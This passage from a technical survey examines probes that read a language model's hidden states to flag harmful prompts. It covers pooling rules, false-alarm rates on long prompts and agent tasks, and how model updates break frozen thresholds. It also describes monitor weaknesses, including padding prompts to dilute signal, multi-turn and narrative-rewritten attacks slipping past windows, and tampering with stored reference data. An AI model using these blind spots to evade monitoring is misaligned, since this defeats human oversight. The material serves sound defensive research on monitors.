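Checks within a task are rarely independent, since the hidden states at each step depend on much of the same earlier text. If the alarms at different steps always fall on the same tasks, the FPR per task stays at p. If they never fall on the same task, the rates add up to np. Whatever the dependence, then,

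p ≤ FPR per task ≤ min(1, np).

If a detector runs 10 checks during a task, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is between 5% and 50%, depending on how often the false alarms coincide. For 100 checks at 1% each, the chance is between 1% and 100%. That range is useless for planning, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole tasks.

If a detector checks a benign task n times and each check has a false-alarm probability of p, it raises np false alarms per task on average, whether or not the checks are independent. For example, 1,000 benign tasks with 100 checks each and a 1% false-alarm rate per check produce 1,000 false alarms on average. These could all come from 10 tasks that raise an alarm at every check, or from about 630 tasks if the checks are independent. Reviewers receive the same number of alarms in both cases, but many more users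 are interrupted in the second.

The choice of unit matters much more for an agent that calls tools a hundred times than for a chatbot that answers one question. Gao counted ten attempts as one case in the AgentDojo result, where a threshold set to flag at most 10% of benign cases flagged 18.7%.

An operator who wants an FPR of 1% over 100 steps could limit the FPR of each step to 0.01%. The upper bound guarantees that this limit is strict enough, but setting the threshold with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent benign steps. Calibrating on whole tasks, as Schirmer and colleagues do on whole answers, is easier because it takes only 299 independent tasks and requires no assumption about how the steps within a task depend on one another.

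A threshold set to give a certain false positive rate (FPR) per task keeps that rate only if the mix of task lengths stays the same. If steps are independent and a threshold gives an FPR of 1% on tasks of 20 steps, the FPR on tasks of 200 steps is 9.6%. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a single threshold doesn't account for how scores may change with the step number, and suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

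### Between the mean and the maximum

Most pooling rules try to avoid dilution without letting one stray token decide the outcome. If z_j is the score of token j, the exponential moving average is

E_j = a·z_j + (1 − a)·E_{j−1}, with E_0 = 0,

and the prompt's score is the highest E_j. With a = 0.5, the current token and the three before it carry about 94% of the weight. A harmful passage therefore counts almost fully at any length, but a long benign prompt gets more chances to cross the threshold, as with a plain maximum.

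An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight. In the version used by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a small neural network first turns each hidden state into a shorter vector y_j. Each of several "heads" then has two learned vectors, q for the weight and v for the score:

score of one head = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j).

The probe adds up the scores of its heads. The learned weights only delay dilution as prompts get longer. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of a benign one (a difference of 5 in q·y). Those 20 tokens carry 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 200 tokens, 13% in one of 20,000 and 0.3% in one of 900,000.

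MultiMax, which the DeepMind team introduced, replaces the weighted average with a maximum for each head:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

Different heads can take their maximum from different tokens. A benign prompt can therefore score high because several unrelated passages each excite one head.

The last rule, the maximum of rolling means, averages over short windows and takes the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues used it with equal weights, and Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention. For one head and a window of w tokens ending at token t, the average is

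R_t = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j), summed over j from t − w + 1 to t,

and the result is the highest R_t. They set w to 10 by default. Dilution can't go beyond the window, and averaging reduces the effect of a single high token, especially when the weights are similar.

This can help greatly when the signal is weak. If the harmful tokens in the model above average 2 instead of 4, a plain maximum catches about 5% of target cases at an FPR of 1% on prompts of 20,000 tokens. A maximum over equally weighted ten-token means catches at least 92%, provided the 20 harmful tokens are adjacent. Most of this advantage disappears if they are scattered through the prompt.

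Evidence from hallucination detection also favours a maximum over a mean on long text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of pooling hidden states to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, in answers limited to 256 or 1,024 tokens. Max pooling had a higher mean AUROC than mean pooling on all three models at both limits. On Mistral-Nemo the gap grew from 8.1 percentage points at the lower limit to 12.1 at the higher one, but on one of the other models it shrank slightly. The prompts and the share of false answers also differed between the two settings, so length alone may not explain these changes.

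### Google DeepMind's test on cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues ran the most demanding published test of pooling on long prompts. Their probes use hidden states from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because such requests resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming.

The training data included short attacks, short ordinary prompts, benign security questions that resemble attacks, and synthetic multi-turn conversations that either escalate to an attack or stay harmless. It contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones. Except for one comparison probe, no probe was trained on long prompts, published jailbreaks, or attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives, all of which appeared in the test.

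The researchers made long benign prompts by padding coding requests from the short test set with public code repositories, to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks similarly, with a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. Because the long benign prompts reuse requests from the short test set, comparing long and short benign prompts isolates the effect of length fairly well, although the padding also adds content.

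They did not set a threshold for a fixed FPR budget. They minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions. The validation data consisted of short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in practice they minimised

50·FPR + 5·(1 − TPR).

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while the TPR rises more than ten times as fast as the FPR. The researchers set the thresholds without using any long prompts, so the long prompts test whether the calibration transfers. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data.

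| Classifier | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long prompts | TPR, long prompts | FPR, multi-turn | TPR, multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.5% | 98.3% | 75.4% | 94.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 64.1% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 98.7% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
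| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.8% | 99.6% | 3.3% | 69.5% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 100% | 9.8% | 79.2% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 97.0% | 11.5% | 73.7% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 95.2% | 6.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 93.9% | 19.7% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 44.6% | 14.8% | 72.6% |

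The results on long prompts closely follow the arithmetic of pooling. The linear probe with a mean missed almost every long attack. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught all of them, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on long ones. The attention probe flagged none of the 812 long benign prompts and caught only 12.1% of the long attacks, which is what dilution would produce. Kramár and colleagues' figures for the attention probe contradict their statement that such probes trigger too often on long inputs.

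The maximum of rolling means caught 97.0% of long attacks with a false positive rate of 1.2%, even with no long prompts in its training data. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked equally well but made training 22 times as expensive, because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found a third remedy that also worked well. Its search used feedback from some long prompts, so its result is weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar lengths.

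Small differences in the table mean little. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 231 long attacks, of which the rolling-means probe would have missed 7 and AlphaEvolve's design 11. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in overall error between the two.

Better pooling did not solve the problem of multi-turn attacks. Every classifier in the table that flagged fewer than 12% of the benign conversations missed at least 20% of the attacks. The benign conversations were designed to imitate attacks, so these false-alarm rates are not estimates for everyday traffic. In a multi-turn attack the intent emerges gradually, and a window of ten tokens may contain nothing suspicious. The maximum of rolling means also missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as narratives, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation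 requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data. The training set contained few multi-turn attacks, so adding more is an obvious first step, though they did not test how much this would help.

The results also depend on the weights used to set the threshold. In an earlier version, the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which produced higher thresholds. At those thresholds, the rolling-means probe flagged only 0.4% of long benign prompts, but its true positive rate fell to 90% on long attacks and 61% on multi-turn attacks. The linear probe with a mean caught no long attacks.

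### Text classifiers and the cascade

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, although it received the whole text and required no pooling rule. Other text classifiers also struggle with long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that, as inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe content that text-based guard models recognised fell by 50 percentage points on average. The share of safe content they classified correctly fell by only 1.3 points, and part of that loss came from answers in an invalid format.

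*LongGuard* also separates the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when benign text filled the extra space, but was still about 67% at 32,000 tokens when the unsafe passage was repeated to fill it. Most of the loss therefore came from the small proportion of unsafe text, and a smaller part from the length.

Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-means probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that runs the probe first. A prompt passes if its probe score is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm if the score is above an upper one. The language model decides the cases in between. At the best setting, the probe sent about 8% of cases to the language model (an appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same setting), and the cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone. At a cheaper setting, the cascade still had a lower error than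 Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

These gains are uncertain. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers picked the best settings by looking at the test data. Nor can a cascade recover an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, since the language model never sees it. A probe that averages over a million tokens would put nearly all long attacks there. Long prompts also cost more to read, so if they land between the thresholds more often than short ones, 8% of cases could account for much more than 8% of the language model's potential cost. (A second check also affects what share of alarms is true.)

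The researchers say that these findings informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini, which is evidence that Google considers such probes practical. But they do not disclose which probe or threshold Google uses, what happens after an alarm, or how often alarms occur on real traffic, so outsiders cannot check the operating point. The published tests cover only prompts, so they do not show how well the probes would detect a harmful answer while the model is writing it.

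### Requiring more than one suspicious window

To stop a harmful answer midway, a service needs a streaming probe, such as the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A few technical terms can trigger a false alarm in such a probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

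Their method starts from the *Constitutional Classifiers++* probe, which averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens. In that probe's training, the highest-scoring windows dominate. He and colleagues instead train on the average of the eight highest windows:

score = (1/K) Σ (the K highest window means), with K = 8.

They also add a penalty for uneven scores among the suspicious windows of benign conversations. Applying the same penalty to harmful conversations tended to worsen detection, perhaps because real evidence of harm can be spread over separate passages.

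The paper reports a TPR 35.55% higher than that of strong streaming baselines at an FPR of 1%. It gives the underlying rates only in a chart and does not make clear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. In the biological tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982.

The eight windows offer less protection than they seem to, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single high-scoring token lies in 16 windows and could account for all eight. Requiring the windows to be some distance apart would be a stricter test of whether the evidence is spread out. In the chemical tests, which measured each component separately, the gains were also modest. The metric was AUROC restricted to FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, with the FPR on a logarithmic scale. On Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 78.9% to 81.0% with the new pooling and to 81.7% with the penalty, while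 the standard deviation between training runs was 1 to 3 points.

On a collection of biological conversations, again with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepMind's design, the maximum of rolling means with attention, reached only 19.6% on this measure, against 68.3% for the new probe. On a test that contrasts attacks with harmless WildChat conversations, the two were close, at 93.4% and 96.0%. The rolling-means probe worked well on million-token prompts about code, but it apparently does poorly when the benign text shares much of its vocabulary with the harmful text. He and colleagues retrained it on other data and a much smaller model, so their result does not contradict DeepMind's, but it is a reason not to choose a pooling rule from a single test.

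Their evaluation also doesn't resolve the problem of frozen thresholds. They set the threshold to give a 1% FPR on each test's own benign cases, and their conversations about weapons averaged around 3,000 tokens. They acknowledge that the probe still does worse on long professional conversations dense with technical terms, where benign discussion can look suspicious for many windows in a row.

### Calibrating by length

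Another approach is to treat prompts of different lengths as different groups. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with stored examples. On safety prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.682 when the stored examples were short. A separate store for long prompts raised it to 0.782, and scoring the prompt in windows raised it further, to 0.808. Averaging the two highest window scores worked better than using only the highest.

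These figures measure ranking, so the developer still has to set a threshold at each length. The operator knows the exact length of every prompt, so separate thresholds for short, medium and long prompts are easy to apply. For agents, the thresholds can depend on the number of steps instead of the number of tokens. But an attacker can lengthen a prompt at will. If a detector catches 90% of short attacks and 20% of long ones, an attacker who discovers this will pad every request.

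## When the monitored model is updated

A company can release a new version of its model while its users, their prompts and the detector's threshold all stay the same. A text classifier's scores for those prompts don't change, but a white-box detector's do, because it scores the hidden states that the model computes from each prompt, and the new version computes different ones.

Suppose a prompt has the hidden state h in the old version and h′ in the new one. The probe learned its weights w and offset b from the old version, so its score changes by

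(w·h′ + b) − (w·h + b) = w·(h′ − h).

Developers train a new version to give better answers, and nothing in that training keeps this difference small. If the difference is the same for every prompt, it is a constant shift, and a new threshold corrects it. A difference that varies between prompts can also change how the detector ranks them, and then moving the threshold is not enough.

### How fine-tuning affects the ranking of cases

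In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and measured their AUROC again after twelve kinds of update. Five of the updates quantise the model. The other seven fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Six of these use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Developers can keep the additional weights separate or merge them into the model afterwards. The seventh, QLoRA, trains the additional weights on top of a quantised model.

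The four probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal data, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that resemble them. The 2,520 completed tests covered six layers and five training runs for each probe, and all started from an AUROC of at least 0.75. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as an operational failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
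|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantisation, five kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the service loads them. The table supports Duan's conclusion that adapting a quantised model is riskier than quantisation alone. It is less clear whether QLoRA is worse than LoRA. The QLoRA row contains only a safety fine-tune, while the LoRA rows average over safety, privacy and general-instruction fine-tunes, and the probe for harmful requests degraded mainly under the safety-related ones.

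Quantisation barely changed detection in Duan's results, but detection was measured only by AUROC and by the TPR at a recomputed threshold. Neither measure changes when all scores shift by a constant, the disturbance that did the most damage at a fixed threshold in Varshney's constructed data. The results therefore show that quantisation preserves the ranking of scores, but an operator who quantises a model still has to check the alarm rate.

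The probes differed widely in how much they lost. These figures cover all twelve updates:

| Probe | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Median change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe among similar safe prompts | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

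The high-stakes probe's median TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by more than any other probe's, although an operator judging by AUROC would consider it fairly safe. Its examples are synthetic, so the figure may not carry over to real conversations. The personal-data probe had big drops more often than any other probe. Duan suggests that it relies on fine distinctions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tunes also directly retrained how the model handles personal data, which may have contributed.

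Most of the information that the probes used was still in the hidden states. In 42 tests, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and it recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair, called realignment, keeps the old probe. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a map A that turns each new hidden state into an approximation of the old one. The probe then computes

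score = w·(Ah′) + b.

Duan tried this on 216 tests, of which 111 needed repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but recovery was often nearly complete. For personal data, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of hidden states made the probes much worse, so fitting a map was not enough by itself to explain the success.

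An operator with many probes may not be able to retest all of them at once. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by their expected loss, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72 for families of update that the predictor had not seen, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

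### Eighteen tests with a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect false alarms. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1% on the old version of a model. Then they ran the same prompts through the new version without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 old-new pairs of publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters.

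The prompts came from two labelled collections, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. Because a 1% threshold depends heavily on which prompts are in the calibration set, Shire and Kim randomly split the benign prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results. They say a probe "fails closed" if its FPR at least doubles after the update, and "fails open" if its FPR falls to half or less.

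In phase 1, every update starts from a base model, a model trained only to continue text. Six of the seven updates turn it into an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses some requests. Phase 2 covers new versions of instruct models and single steps of the training that produces them. These steps include SFT, which trains a model on example answers, and DPO, which trains it to prefer some answers to others. Phase 1 uses Aegis prompts except in the two rows marked W, and phase 2 uses only WildGuardMix.

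| Phase | Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before → after | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Mistral-7B to instruct | 17.38 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.0058 |
| 1 | Mistral-7B to instruct (W) | 9.52 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.0039 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B to instruct | 6.78 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.0014 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to instruct | 2.40 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.0048 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to instruct (W) | 2.08 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.0050 |
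| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B to instruct | 2.15 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.0042 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B to instruct | 1.58 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.0040 |
| 1 | OLMo-2-7B to instruct | 3.15 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.0043 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.22 | 42.0% → 57.0% | −0.0002 |
| 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.0043 |
| 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.0006 |
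| 2 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.0040 |
| 2 | Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.0010 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.0030 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | +0.0004 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.0000 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.0007 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | −0.0001 |

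The threshold failed closed in eight of the nine phase 1 tests and two of the nine phase 2 tests. It failed open in one test. The largest rise in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12% on Aegis prompts, came when Mistral-7B became an instruct model. The table gives the ratio as 17.38 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. For a service with a million benign prompts a day, daily false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 probes were still sound by Duan's criteria.

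The TPR rose in all ten tests that failed closed, as it does in the two-Gaussian example when every score goes up. But when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2, false alarms nearly disappeared and the TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. This happened in only one test, so we can't estimate from it how often updates make a detector fail open.

The classification is fragile for four of the ten tests that failed closed, because their ratios were close enough to 2 that some divisions of the prompts put them below it. A threshold near the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores also often misses its target before any update. Among the seven phase 1 updates on Aegis prompts, only those for Mistral and Gemma were followed by a miss clearly larger than this ordinary error. At a target of 5%, the miss was clearly larger for six of the seven, although fewer of the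 18 tests passed the twofold mark (five failed closed and one failed open). Shire and Kim do not know why the two measures diverge.

The overall FPR can also stay nearly the same while the probe flags many more safe prompts of a particular kind. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini barely changed the FPR on WildGuardMix, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. In one layer of Mistral-7B, the change to an instruct model raised the share of these prompts flagged from 5.3% to 48.0%.

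A small neural network reading the same hidden states failed closed in seven of the nine phase 1 tests, so the problem is not specific to linear probes. Nor is it caused by a change of hardware. When Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of chip, the FPR stayed within 0.3% of its old value. Comparing the two models' hidden states is no substitute for measuring the FPR. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure with a maximum of 1 was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet false alarms tripled.

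Duan's AUROCs often fell after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim's hardly changed. The choice of layer may partly explain this, since Duan combined results from six layers and Shire and Kim's 18 tests use the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers in phase 1, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's average over tokens. When Shire and Kim switched to the last token for OLMo-2's step from base model to SFT, AUROC fell by nearly 0.048 instead of rising slightly. The layer changed with that switch too, so the result does not isolate the effect of reading only the last token.

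### Why the two phases are not comparable

The experiment cannot establish that turning a base model into an instruct model breaks thresholds while later updates mostly don't, because several other things change between the phases. In phase 1, both models receive the plain prompt, and the probe averages over all its tokens. In phase 2, instruct models receive the prompt inside their chat template, the markup that separates the user's message from the rest, and the probe averages over the user's tokens only. Most phase 1 tests use Aegis, which is absent from phase 2. The calibration sets also grow from 1,000 to 5,000 benign prompts.

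Even within phase 2, both updates that failed closed changed the input as well as the weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system message, and OLMo-2 switches from plain text to a chat template. When the probe read the last position instead of the average, the OLMo-2 update no longer failed closed, and the Llama and Qwen2-to-Qwen2.5 updates failed open. The same update can therefore raise or lower the FPR, depending on how the probe reads the prompt.

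Other work gives this conclusion some support. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission, *The Base Case* (2026), that set a threshold for a 5% FPR and kept it fixed across stages of training in two model families. The FPR changed less when the updated model had already had some instruction training than when it was the base model.

Shire and Kim recorded many of their predictions in dated entries in their private repository before they had the results. They also fixed the rule for choosing the phase 2 updates before they had any phase 2 test scores, but no surviving rule explains how they chose the phase 1 updates. They did not predict the headline counts of eight, two and one, and they chose the twofold cut after seeing the first phase 1 scores. Their most important advance predictions were about how well the mean and spread of benign scores explain the change in FPR. Of the 107 predictions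 in the registry, 69 held and 24 failed. In at least 16 of the failures, they had predicted a larger effect than the data showed.

In a separate, cleaner comparison of different kinds of training, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on general instructions (Alpaca) and another on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF), with identical settings. After 25 steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. After 400 steps, it was still about 12 times its target with the safety data. Contrary to their prediction, more training did not make the damage worse. They trained only once on each dataset, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

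The probe's geometry helps explain the difference. If d is the average change in the benign hidden states and θ is its angle to the probe's direction w, the mean benign score changes by ‖w‖·‖d‖·cos θ. After 25 steps at the probe's own layer, ‖d‖ was 51 and cos θ was 0.041 for the safety data, so the benign states moved about 2.1 along w on average. For the general data, ‖d‖ was 29 and cos θ was −0.001, so they moved about 0.04 in the opposite direction. Both shifts were nearly perpendicular to w, but the safety shift was large enough for its small component along w to matter. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they don't claim to have shown the cause.

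### Estimating the new false-positive rate

If benign hidden states have the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ, a linear probe gives them scores with

mean μ = w·m + b and standard deviation σ = √(wᵀΣw).

An update changes m and Σ, so it moves the benign scores from μ₀ and σ₀ to μ₁ and σ₁. The two-moment account of Shire and Kim supposes that the distribution otherwise keeps its shape. (The mean and the standard deviation are its first two moments, loosely speaking.) Each old score x then becomes

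x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀.

The new score reaches the threshold T if

x ≥ μ₀ + (T − μ₁)·σ₀/σ₁.

The modelled FPR is therefore the share of old benign scores at or above the value on the right. Suppose T is 2.326, and the benign scores' mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The value on the right is then (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.522, so every benign prompt that used to score at least 1.522 now raises an alarm.

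The two-moment account fits the data well. In phase 2, Shire and Kim applied it to 63 combinations of update and layer. Its estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in FPR in 90.5% of them, above the 80% they had predicted. An account that used only the change in mean was that accurate in 73.0%. In the 22 combinations where the FPR moved substantially, the rates were 77% for the two-moment account and 41% for the mean-only one. The two-moment account uses the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it models, so it is an explanation of the change, not a forecast.

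Their estimated-rate check turns this account into a test that an operator can run after an update. The operator scores the stored calibration prompts through the new version, computes μ₁ and σ₁, and treats the scores as normally distributed:

estimated FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁).

The check divides this by the same formula with μ₀ and σ₀, and it fires if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, the rate rises from 1% to 1 − Φ(1.522), or 6.4%, so the ratio is 6.4 and the check fires. The shift in the mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would have raised it to 2.6%. At a threshold set for 5%, the same update would raise the FPR to 17%. The ratio would be only 3.4, but the update would add more than twice as many false alarms as it does at the 1% threshold.

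Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of phase 1 test and layer. On an average division of the prompts, the FPR had doubled or halved in 103 of them, which they call damaged. They compared the check with an AUROC rule built from Duan's two criteria for damage, and with two other tests of the stored benign prompts:

| Check after an update | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
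|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting alarms on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule misses nearly every damaged case because it measures a different kind of damage. The general test, which compares the two score distributions as a whole, flags almost half of the harmless updates. Counting alarms works about as well as the estimated-rate check and is simpler. With few stored prompts, though, the estimate has an advantage because its mean and standard deviation use every score, while 200 prompts yield only about two alarms at an FPR of 1%. Shire and Kim predicted that the estimate would separate damaged from undamaged cases better with 200 prompts, and it did.

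These percentages have no confidence intervals, and the layers of one model are not independent tests. The check also performed unevenly. For Qwen2.5 it missed about two thirds of the few damaged layers, and for the change from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 it flagged two of the three undamaged layers.

Since the check uses only benign prompts, it cannot detect an update that lowers the scores of target cases but leaves benign scores unchanged. To measure the TPR, an operator also has to keep labelled target cases, run them through each new version of the model, and score them.

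### What each repair restores

The simplest repair is to rescore the stored benign prompts with the new version and reset the threshold from those scores. In the nine phase 1 tests, this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method needs no new labels, but it does need the text of the prompts, not just their old scores. The prompts must also resemble current traffic, for the same reasons that apply to calibration on curated prompts. Shire and Kim used the plain quantile, so an operator who wants 95% confidence that the FPR is within its limit would set the threshold at a higher-ranking score.

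Resetting the alarm threshold takes the same pass of prompts through the model as the estimated-rate check, so an operator can reset it after every update, whether or not the check flags a shift. The check is still worth running because a large shift suggests that the TPR may have changed too.

A reset does not always restore the old TPR. After the Mistral-7B update and a reset, the TPR was 35.1% on Aegis prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% on WildGuardMix, compared with 71.3%. In the other seven tests, the TPR after the reset was close to or above its old value.

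If the operator has no stored benign prompts, quantile transfer uses unlabelled traffic instead. It sets the new threshold so that the same share of traffic reaches it in the new version as reached the old threshold in the old version. This worked nearly as well as a reset when target cases made up 1% of the traffic both before and after the update. If their share rises, however, the new threshold ends up too high. For example, a threshold with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 40% flags about 1.4% of the traffic when 1% of it consists of target cases. If target cases then rise to 5% of the traffic, they make up most of the 1.4% that the new threshold flags. In the experiments, a rise from 1% to 5% cut the FPR to less than a third of its target and the TPR to between 21% and 32%. Running one saved sample of traffic through both versions avoids the problem because the mix of cases stays the same.

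Restandardisation adjusts the probe's input and leaves the threshold unchanged. These probes subtract a mean from each number in the hidden state and divide by a standard deviation, both computed from training prompts, half of them harmful. Recomputing these values on the same training prompts in the new version brought the FPR to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. Recomputing them on live traffic brought the FPR to between 5 and 24 times its target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine tests. Live traffic is almost entirely benign, so its mean is much closer to a typical benign prompt than the old mean was, and subtracting it raises the scores of benign prompts.

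Realignment worked well by Duan's standard but did not reliably fix the FPR. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map on the stored benign prompts in 27 tests, the 18 on released models and nine on their own fine-tuned models. The FPR was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with a regression map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. This doesn't contradict Duan, who measured only AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, the AUROC had not needed repair. A map can bring the hidden states for most prompts close to their old values and still misplace the few benign prompts near the threshold, which determine the FPR.

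| Repair | What the operator needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Reset of the threshold | Stored benign prompts that resemble current traffic | The FPR |
| Quantile transfer | Unlabelled traffic with the same share of target cases before and after | The FPR |
| Restandardisation | Prompts with the same mix of classes as the training set | The FPR, approximately |
| Realignment | The same unlabelled prompts run through both versions | The ranking, but often not the FPR |
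| Retraining | Labelled prompts run through the new version | The ranking; the threshold has to be set again |

It makes sense for an operator to reset the threshold first, since that takes the least effort, and then measure the TPR on stored target cases. If the TPR is still too low, the update has probably made the detector worse at ranking cases, and realignment or retraining may help. Both change the scores, so the operator has to reset the threshold again after either one. Anyone who can tamper with an update or with the stored reference data can defeat these checks and repairs, so an operator has to protect both.

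### Probes that carry over to other models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make the probe's input less sensitive to updates. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by how far its hidden state u lies from the hidden state v of each anchor, measured as an angle:

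distance = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖)).

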